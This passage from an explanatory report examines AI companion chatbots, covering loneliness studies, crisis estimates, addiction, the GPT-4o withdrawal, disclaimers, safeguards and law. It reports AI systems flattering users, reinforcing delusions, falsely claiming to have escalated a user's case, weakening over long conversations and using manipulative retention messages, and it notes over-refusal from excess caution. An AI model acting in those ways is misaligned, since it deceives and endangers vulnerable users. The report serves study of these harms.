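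For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) designed a chatbot, Sam, using findings about what makes relationships work. Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, notes that chatting with Sam generally made students feel good at the time, but the relief didn't last.

The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. New students also have a lot to gain from meeting each other. For someone awake at night with nobody to text, the journal is the more relevant comparison.

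The same review describes a six-week study with a better result. College students who used a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing than those who didn't get the app. A chatbot designed mainly to keep people company might not have the same effect.

### What happens over a year

No trial covered here lasted longer than six weeks, so evidence about longer use comes from surveys that follow people without assigning them a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a dedicated companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using it.

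Users who had been more deeply involved at the start tended to remain so, and those who were more involved at follow-up had lower wellbeing. Less time with people in person accounted for much of the link, which was small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 of wellbeing:

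0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing through lost company

The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so this result could mean that chatbots displace friends or that people turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends. An earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory found lower wellbeing among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). That study also doesn't establish whether companion use came before the lower wellbeing or after it.

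*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* examines the order of events more directly, using four surveys over 12 months of more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict later connection. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The second result is probably more reliable because it uses the more stable measure.

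### How relief and harm can both be true

Suppose a man's loneliness is 40 out of 100 every evening, and half an hour with a chatbot lowers it to 34, but it returns to 40 by the next evening. Because he spends his evenings chatting, he stops going to a weekly quiz and gradually loses touch with the people there. His loneliness before each chat rises by a quarter of a point a week. After a year it is 53 before a chat and 47 after, so he is lonelier after chatting than he was before chatting a year earlier. A study of a single conversation would find a 6-point drop, while a study comparing his loneliness before chats a year apart would find a 13-point rise.

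This man is invented, and nobody has shown that his case is typical. If the chatbot had replaced evenings of watching television alone, he would have had the nightly relief without losing anything. The outcome depends heavily on what the chatbot replaces, which few of these studies measured. It also depends on the person. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. An average effect close to zero, like the one in Kirk's trial, could therefore include people the chatbot helped and people it harmed.

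### A small group of heavy users

OpenAI's study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or using affectionate language. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice feature with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

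In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. Yet in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, rather than that voice makes people emotional.

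### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer converted the estimates into numbers of people.

| What the conversations indicated | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
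|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows shouldn't be added together.)

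OpenAI warns that these figures could change substantially. As with Anthropic's count of affective conversations, a few false alarms can inflate the count for a rare category. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would add up to 0.05% of users, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The figures could also be too low, because many people in crisis never mention it to ChatGPT.

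Even accurate counts wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused the problem. They don't distinguish people who were already suicidal when they opened ChatGPT for help from people whose despair deepened over months of conversations with it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how users were doing before they started and how similar people fared without the chatbot. Individual histories can be better evidence of cause, as with the transcripts of Allan Brooks's delusion. Some families have made causal claims in lawsuits over deaths, which a later section covers.

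Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's category covers signs that the attachment harms a person's relationships or wellbeing, or leads them to neglect their obligations. The figure doesn't show whether the person would otherwise have had fuller relationships or just more time alone.

### Reports of addiction

Some users describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 of their Reddit posts and comments and identified three types of addiction. In "escapist roleplay" (125 entries), users became absorbed in fictional worlds. In "pseudosocial companion" (86), they became attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In "epistemic rabbit hole" (13), they compulsively asked questions and followed up ideas. Many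 of the other entries had too little detail to classify.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and their chest hurt when they did anything else. The product itself could also make leaving harder. In 2025, Character.AI told users who went to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

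Shen and colleagues found these posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and kept only those whose writers said they had the problem. The sample can show what kinds of trouble people report, but not how many users have it or which kind is most common among them. Nobody examined the writers, and some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. The evidence for the third kind is only 13 entries, but this kind is relevant to general assistants because it requires no persona or romance. It also fits the MIT and OpenAI trial's finding that heavy users who discussed impersonal topics became more dependent.

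### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The clearest public sign of attachment to a general assistant came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the newer models "cold" and "soulless" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it in February 2026.

Many users wrote about losing GPT-4o as if someone close to them had died. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote of their companion, Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected reactions from the first days after the change to GPT-5, a Japanese user described crying all morning. Some English-language comments in the same collection simply complained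 that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

The protest was about more than grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts by theme. Of these, 30% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, 11% were about organising the campaign, and about 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. People who felt nothing had little reason to post, so these shares don't show how common grief was among ChatGPT users.

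Users' grief at losing GPT-4o is less surprising given Kirk's trial, where participants showed measurable sadness at parting after only four weeks of short conversations. GPT-4o's users had often talked to it for much longer. Their grief is strong evidence of attachment, but not that the attachment was harmful, because people can also grieve for something that was good for them. The distress was itself a harm, and one that human friendship rarely involves, since a single company's decision took the same companion away from all of its users.

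## What do companies tell users about the limits, and do the warnings work?

Companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, mostly in their terms of use and in a short line under the message box. Experiments suggest that general warnings make people more sceptical without making them much better at telling true answers from false ones. Researchers have less evidence about reminders that a chatbot isn't human, and some think the reminders could harm isolated users.

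### What a warning can tell the user

Five kinds of disclosure could be relevant to a man with high blood pressure who asks a chatbot at midnight whether he can take ibuprofen and adds that he has nobody else to ask.

| Disclosure | What it would tell him | Where companies usually put it |
|---|---|---|
| It can be wrong | The answer about ibuprofen may be false | Terms of use, the line under the message box |
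| It is not a professional | No pharmacist has checked the answer | Terms of use, sometimes the reply itself |
| It is not a person | Nobody is sitting up with him | The start of a chat, or reminders during it |
| This is an advertisement | A company paid for the link to a painkiller | A label beside the ad |
| It keeps what you write | The company may store the details of his health, and its staff may read them | Privacy statement, memory settings |

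A warning's usefulness depends partly on where it appears. Consider a man who takes blood pressure medicine and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. He probably accepted the terms without reading them when he signed up. The line under the message box is the same whether an answer is true or false, so it doesn't help him tell which answers are wrong. In the conversation, the chatbot can give a warning specific to his question, for example by explaining that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood pressure medicines and asking which one he takes. Developers often publish more detailed test results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model, but hardly anyone with a question like his will look there.

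### Copilot, "for entertainment purposes only"

In 2024, Suleyman promised that Copilot would eventually accompany people to a doctor's appointment. Microsoft (2025) put new consumer terms into effect in October 2025. They began with "Welcome to Copilot, your personal AI companion!" but also said "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice.

The clause became a public joke in April 2026, after users posted it on social media and some compared it to the small print of psychics and ghost hunters. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted it with Microsoft's marketing of Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. That was partly unfair, because the terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office product, unless a particular app says otherwise. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls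 Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explained that businesses have different terms. But the clause covered the consumer version, the one Microsoft had sold as a companion.

A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase "for entertainment purposes" was "legacy language" from Copilot's origin as a search companion in Bing, that it no longer reflected how people used the product, and that the next update would change it. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reported the statement. The phrase does date back to Bing. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* used it to describe the service and told people not to rely on the service for "advice of any kind".

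The warning's age doesn't fully explain why it was still in the terms, because Microsoft edited it in October 2025, the same month the company pitched Copilot most fully as a companion. Microsoft said it had rewritten and reorganised the terms to make them clearer and simpler. In that rewrite, it added the word "only" to the warning and narrowed it from all advice to important advice.

The clause probably did more to protect Microsoft than to inform users. It appeared in a list of legal disclaimers, just before a statement that the company makes no warranty. Microsoft's general Services Agreement, which also applies to Copilot, limits what users can recover to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. An earlier passage in the Copilot terms was more helpful. In it, Microsoft warned that replies may "seem convincing"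 but be incomplete or inaccurate, and told users to check information before acting on it.

Microsoft revised its Services Agreement in September 2026. Its summary of the main changes, *Updates*, says the company renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The summary doesn't mention the entertainment clause, which was in the separate Copilot terms, so the revision doesn't show whether Microsoft kept its promise to change the clause's wording. The version ConductAtlas captured that month forbids using the AI services without appropriate human oversight for decisions that could seriously affect someone's finances, job prospects or legal position. Digital Trends quoted an earlier version, which said the services were not substitutes for professional advice.

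These rules suit a work tool better than a toy, as does Microsoft's recent marketing, which in November 2026 described Copilot on its sign-in page as "AI built to help you get things done". But Microsoft's merger of its consumer and office apps may make it harder for users to tell which terms apply to them.

### What other companies' terms say

OpenAI's terms make users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk". The terms also tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. ITPro found very similar wording in the terms of xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic's terms warned that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate".

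In its additional terms for generative AI, dated August 2023, Google told users not to rely on its services for professional advice, including advice on mental health, medicine, law and finance. Meta's AI terms in 2025 prohibited users from seeking medical, financial or legal advice from its chatbots.

Under OpenAI's wording, the man with the headache can use ChatGPT's answer if he also checks the leaflet in the packet. Under Copilot's October 2025 terms, he was not supposed to rely on the answer, and under Meta's he may have broken the rules by asking. Yet companies build these assistants to answer everyday questions about health, and users have little reason to take a warning seriously if it rules out something the product readily does. The companies also don't state in these clauses how often their chatbots are wrong about medicines.

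### Do accuracy warnings change what people do?

A warning can reduce people's reliance on a chatbot without improving their decisions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test or estimate quantities from images. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind trust: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving the model's final answer for people to work out. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some situations, people even became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

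For example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 true and 10 false. A general warning makes a user doubt every answer a little, so they reject 20 at random, which on average means 18 true answers and 2 false ones. If the chatbot instead marks the 12 answers it rates as least certain, and 7 of these are false, a user who rejects those 12 loses 5 true answers and avoids 7 of the 10 false ones.

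Wording also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

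This is encouraging for companion chatbots, because they could flag a guess in the same conversational voice that makes it sound reliable. But the hedges have to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. A model that adds "I'm not sure" to every reply gives users no more information than a general warning does. Participants in both experiments also had no relationship with the system they used, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may dismiss the same hedge as modesty.

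### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they aren't human (a later section covers these). Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect mandatory reminders to reduce risks much for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". The man asking about ibuprofen, for example, knows he isn't talking to a person, and that may be why he felt able to ask at midnight.

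The researchers describe two ways a reminder could do harm. It could further distress someone who is already upset, by reminding them that they are fundamentally separate from the thing they are confiding in, The Independent reported. According to WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, the researchers also think people reminded that a chatbot is artificial may be more willing to share intimate details, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. This is plausible because people may worry less about being judged by a machine.

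The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment and does not measure either risk. The researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to MSUToday (2026). Laestadius also wants to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them.

An opinion essay in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders. It came out five months before the paper, so it doesn't answer these objections directly. The essay recommends that in emotionally sensitive conversations, a chatbot tell users repeatedly, not just once, that it is an AI system with clear limits. If someone shows signs of despair or psychosis, it recommends that the chatbot also stop reflecting their delusions back at them and direct them to human support.

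The two sides disagree most about users who are lonely and in distress. The essay recommends reminding them often that they are talking to an AI, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could hurt people in that state. Offering human support partly addresses this concern. A reminder alone could leave a lonely person feeling that nobody is there, but adding a way to reach someone who is available gives them an alternative.

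The case of Allan Brooks, whose three-week delusion an earlier section describes, shows why the essay's point about limits matters. Brooks believed ChatGPT's claim that it had reported his case to OpenAI. A reminder that ChatGPT couldn't contact anyone at OpenAI might have corrected him, whereas a reminder that it wasn't human wouldn't have.

The closest experimental evidence concerns labels on single replies. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied whether a supportive reply was written by an AI or a human, and which of the two it was labelled as coming from. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. However, those participants learned the supposed source from the label, whereas regular ChatGPT users already know they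 are talking to an AI. To find out whether reminders reduce attachment, researchers would need to randomly assign regular users to different reminders and follow them for weeks, measuring distress as well as attachment.

### Why knowing a fact may not change a feeling

Joseph Weizenbaum encountered the problem with his chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, so she surely knew it was a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

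The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers one explanation in *Alief and Belief* (2008). People who step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but many still feel afraid. Gendler calls an automatic response to how things appear an "alief", and it can persist even when it contradicts a person's beliefs. Similarly, a user may believe nobody is there and still respond to a chatbot that uses their name, asks about yesterday's headache and pauses before delivering bad news. A single reminder competes with many such cues every day. This may be why a character's suicide threat scared one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees even though she knew it wasn't real.

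People can also become attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it. A man may like a chatbot because it answers at midnight, never gets tired of him and won't tell his family. All three are true because it isn't human, so reminding him of that gives him no reason to like it less. Reminders should work better on people who hold a false belief, such as a child who thinks the character misses her.

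Besides adding warnings, companies can reduce the cues that contradict them. The warning "This is not a person" is hard to take seriously beneath a message in which the chatbot claims to have been lonely. Suleyman has promoted Copilot as a companion, but he now makes a related argument in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*. He calls for laws and shared norms on how AI models present themselves to users, and warns against surrendering to the illusion that AI is sentient.

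Disclosures about storage may affect behaviour more, because they give many users new information. In Copilot's October 2025 terms, Microsoft said that people at the company might process conversations, and advised users not to share anything they didn't want it to review. Microsoft had recommended Copilot's voice mode for venting after a hard day, which is difficult to do while following that advice. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, the company's September 2026 privacy statement lets signed-in users manage what Copilot remembers, but also allows Microsoft to personalise Copilot with data from Bing and the Edge browser. If the man saw a short notice about this before he typed, he could still ask about ibuprofen without mentioning that he had nobody else to ask.

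## What safeguards have companies built, and how well do they hold?

Companies have added safeguards at almost every stage of a conversation, from estimating the user's age to offering a helpline number. Since 2025, chatbots have become much better at responding to someone in obvious crisis. There is far less evidence that the safeguards limit everyday dependence, and researchers have rarely tested them in conversations as long as those with the worst outcomes.

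Several of these safeguards could apply if a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT late on a school night, "I like talking to you more than real people."

### Working out who is under 18

The stricter rules for teenagers help this boy only if the software treats him as one. People can lie about their date of birth, so OpenAI (2025) described plans for a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the rules for anyone the company knows or predicts to be under 18. The model shouldn't take part in romantic role play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it has tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or someone else they trust.

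If the predictor classifies the boy as an adult, he loses these protections, and if it classifies a 30-year-old as a child, ChatGPT may refuse her reasonable requests. OpenAI's published tests of the rules for teenagers don't measure either error, because the company ran them with the protections switched on. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories, including emotional reliance and self-harm.

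A month later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas during extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both results can be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be good enough for children.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and manage how ChatGPT behaves. These controls work only if a parent sets them up. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, cites a survey in which two-thirds of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI.

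### The rules companies write for their models

In the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users or simply agree with them. In October 2025, the company also made it more explicit that its models should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

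Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, addresses engagement more directly. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should also care whether they have other support. Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

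Under either set of rules, the chatbot can respond kindly to the boy's remark but shouldn't encourage him to prefer the chatbot to people. But written rules have no effect until a company trains a model to follow them. For example, the Model Spec already opposed sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Training against emotional reliance

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to handle such remarks in an update on 3 October 2025. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' answers. In OpenAI's example, a user makes almost the same remark as the boy, and the new model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then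 asks what makes talking to it feel easier than talking to people, a thoughtful question that also gives the user a reason to keep chatting.

OpenAI measured the update in three ways.

| Subject | Clinicians' ratings: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated test: replies that met OpenAI's standard, August to October 2025 | OpenAI's estimate for real use: fewer substandard replies than in August |
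|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the August scores don't mean that half of ordinary replies about loneliness were bad.

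The automated test showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings did. On emotional reliance, the share of failing replies fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians found only 42% fewer undesired replies. If anything, the clinicians' figure should have been larger, because they compared the update with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already reported that the first version of GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two methods used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained the model towards the same guides that the automated graders applied. The clinicians' ratings are also approximate, since they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

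The update may have made the model slightly less reliable on facts. On a test of short factual questions, the new version's accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published results that offer a check on the companies' own figures. It tested 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed suicide. They still sometimes failed when a user presented a crisis as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes to loved ones.

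OpenAI has changed its tests since 2025, so its later system cards don't continue the series of figures it published that year. It tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users who responded to the model's replies, and measured the share of the model's messages that followed OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than the previous model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) added a public test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October system card for two smaller models, includes the test.

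Anthropic's recent results have been less steady. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai, had largely fixed the problem. In July, it found that Opus 5 did about as well on user wellbeing as the model before it. In September, it called the safety results for Mythos 5.1 mixed, and again found that the system prompt helped. Changing a system prompt is quick, but it doesn't protect people who use Claude through another company's product with different instructions.

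### Detecting a crisis

Besides training, which affects every reply, companies run separate programs, called classifiers, that look for signs of crisis. When Anthropic's classifier detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, the software shows a banner with helplines. OpenAI can route a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it replies. OpenAI also has people review some threats to harm others. In 2025 the company said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police.

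Transluce compared the models in consumer apps with the same models supplied directly to developers. Apart from the banners, the apps weren't generally safer. This suggests that most of the recent improvement came from training, and that the banner is the main safeguard added by the apps' own software.

Crises are hard to detect because so few conversations involve one. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in danger in a given week. A detector on a sensitive setting might find 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, while a strict setting might find 60% and wrongly flag 0.1%.

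| Per million users | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger, flagged | 1,350 | 900 |
| People in danger, missed | 150 | 600 |
| Other people, wrongly flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |

For the sensitive setting, the share of alerts that are correct is:

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The strict setting raises that share to about 47% but misses 450 more people in danger. Compared with the strict setting, the sensitive one produces about 20 extra false alarms for each extra person it finds. That tradeoff seems good if the alert only displays a helpline number, but terrible if it sends police to someone's home. A company could reasonably use the sensitive setting for the helpline banner and the strict one for anything more intrusive. For a product with a billion weekly users, the sensitive setting would still produce about ten million false alarms a week.

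These error rates are invented. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, but it published neither error rate with its October 2025 results.

False alarms cause problems even when nobody calls the police. Someone who jokes that an exam is killing them may find a helpline banner patronising and ignore a later one when they need help. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that caution about mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted by HODL FM).

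Detecting a problem also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Adler showed that safety classifiers could detect Allan Brooks's delusion, but the conversation still went on for weeks.

### Break reminders and chatbots that disagree

The boy's message isn't an emergency, so a crisis detector probably wouldn't flag it. A break reminder suits him better. ChatGPT shows users, including teenagers, what OpenAI calls gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Unlike the "before you go" messages in some companion apps, these encourage users to pause, but a user can dismiss one and keep typing. OpenAI's October 2025 measurements covered the quality of replies, not whether the reminders led anyone to stop.

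Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI began letting free users keep chatting without waiting for a limit to reset. OpenAI presumably introduced the limit to save computing power, but the limit also forced people to take a break. The company announced new safeguards for teenagers at the same time.

Another approach is to let users choose a chatbot that argues with them. Microsoft introduced Copilot's "real talk" style in October 2025 for signed-in adults in the United States. It was supposed to challenge users' assumptions "with care" while adapting to their manner, two aims that could easily conflict. Microsoft's announcement included no test results. It is unclear whether real talk remained available after the 2026 merger of Microsoft's Copilot apps, which removed several consumer features.

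People who turn on an optional mode that challenges them probably need it less than those who don't. Someone convinced that he is saving the world is unlikely to look for a setting that makes the chatbot disagree with him. Instructions in the system prompt, like those in the FIGS experiments, would apply to every user.

### Limits on romantic and sexual role play

Companies limit romance with their chatbots through training, written rules and classifiers. Microsoft, for example, used a classifier to detect flirtation with Copilot. Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, ChatGPT should decline if a teenage boy asks it to be his girlfriend.

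Such limits can work. Snapchat's My AI, for example, turned down a tester posing as a teenage girl. But they depend on what a company wants to sell. Claypool noted in January 2026 that Altman had announced plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. If a product allows sexual content for adults, the age predictor matters even more, because one wrong guess could expose a teenager to it.

### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

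In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. One likely reason is that the company's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so after several hours they are a tiny part of the text the model receives. Much of the rest may be the user's beliefs and the model's own agreement with them, and a model tends to continue the patterns already in a text.

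Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe, and the replies are independent of each other, the chance that all of them are safe is:

20 replies: 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

200 replies: 0.99^200 ≈ 13%

Real replies aren't independent, because one bad answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next. Even so, the calculation shows why OpenAI's measure for Astra, the share of safe messages, can be high and still hide a serious problem for the heaviest users.

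Independent tests support the concern, though none lasted as long as Brooks's conversation. In FIGS, almost all the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply, and Replika became less critical of its tester over time. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, so its encouraging results are weak evidence of what happens after a thousand. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but the company ran that test itself.

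Memory creates two further problems. A stored profile can make a model more agreeable, as the Meta study found, and warning signs can be spread across separate chats. If the boy said on Monday that he was giving away his guitar and asked on Thursday how many painkillers are dangerous, the question would look much more worrying alongside the earlier message.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy for the second problem. A model trained for safety writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single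 long conversation, OpenAI's wider updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question as dangerous. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with the notes and without them.

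### Voluntary measures and the incentive to keep people talking

Companies argue for voluntary measures on the grounds that they can see problems first and fix them quickly. OpenAI can measure failures in real conversations and release a new model within months, while a legislature might take years to agree on a rule. The companies have also accepted some drawbacks. Altman, for example, admitted that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many people. Transluce's results support part of this case, because models from several companies improved a great deal. But lawsuits and new laws were also putting pressure on the companies, so the results don't show that goodwill was the reason.

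Claypool argues that companies that profit from attention have a strong incentive to exploit the features that cause overuse instead of reducing them. Claypool also quotes Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, on why the company decided not to become a mental health service. Its internal research had found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, illness or divorce, and Kuyda saw "health and PR risks" in catering to "people on the edge". But those people were already using the app, so the decision didn't remove the risk to them.

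The critics' argument is stronger for break reminders than for better replies to messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts. Very few messages show such signs, so improving the replies reduces use only slightly and may prevent deaths and lawsuits. An effective break reminder, however, would shorten the conversations of ChatGPT's heaviest users. OpenAI could test whether its reminders do this by showing them to a random half of those users.

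## What does the law require of companion chatbots?

Most laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond to signs of suicide risk and to tell users they are talking to a machine. They protect children more than adults, and few restrict flattery or emotional dependence. Some may not cover general assistants, depending on how they define a companion.

Suppose a retired woman called Nora talks every evening to a chatbot that its company calls a general assistant. It has a warm voice, remembers her late husband's name and asks how she has been sleeping. She calls it a friend and also uses it to check train times.

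### California

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship across conversations. The definition depends on what a product can do, whatever the company calls it, so it very probably covers Nora's assistant.

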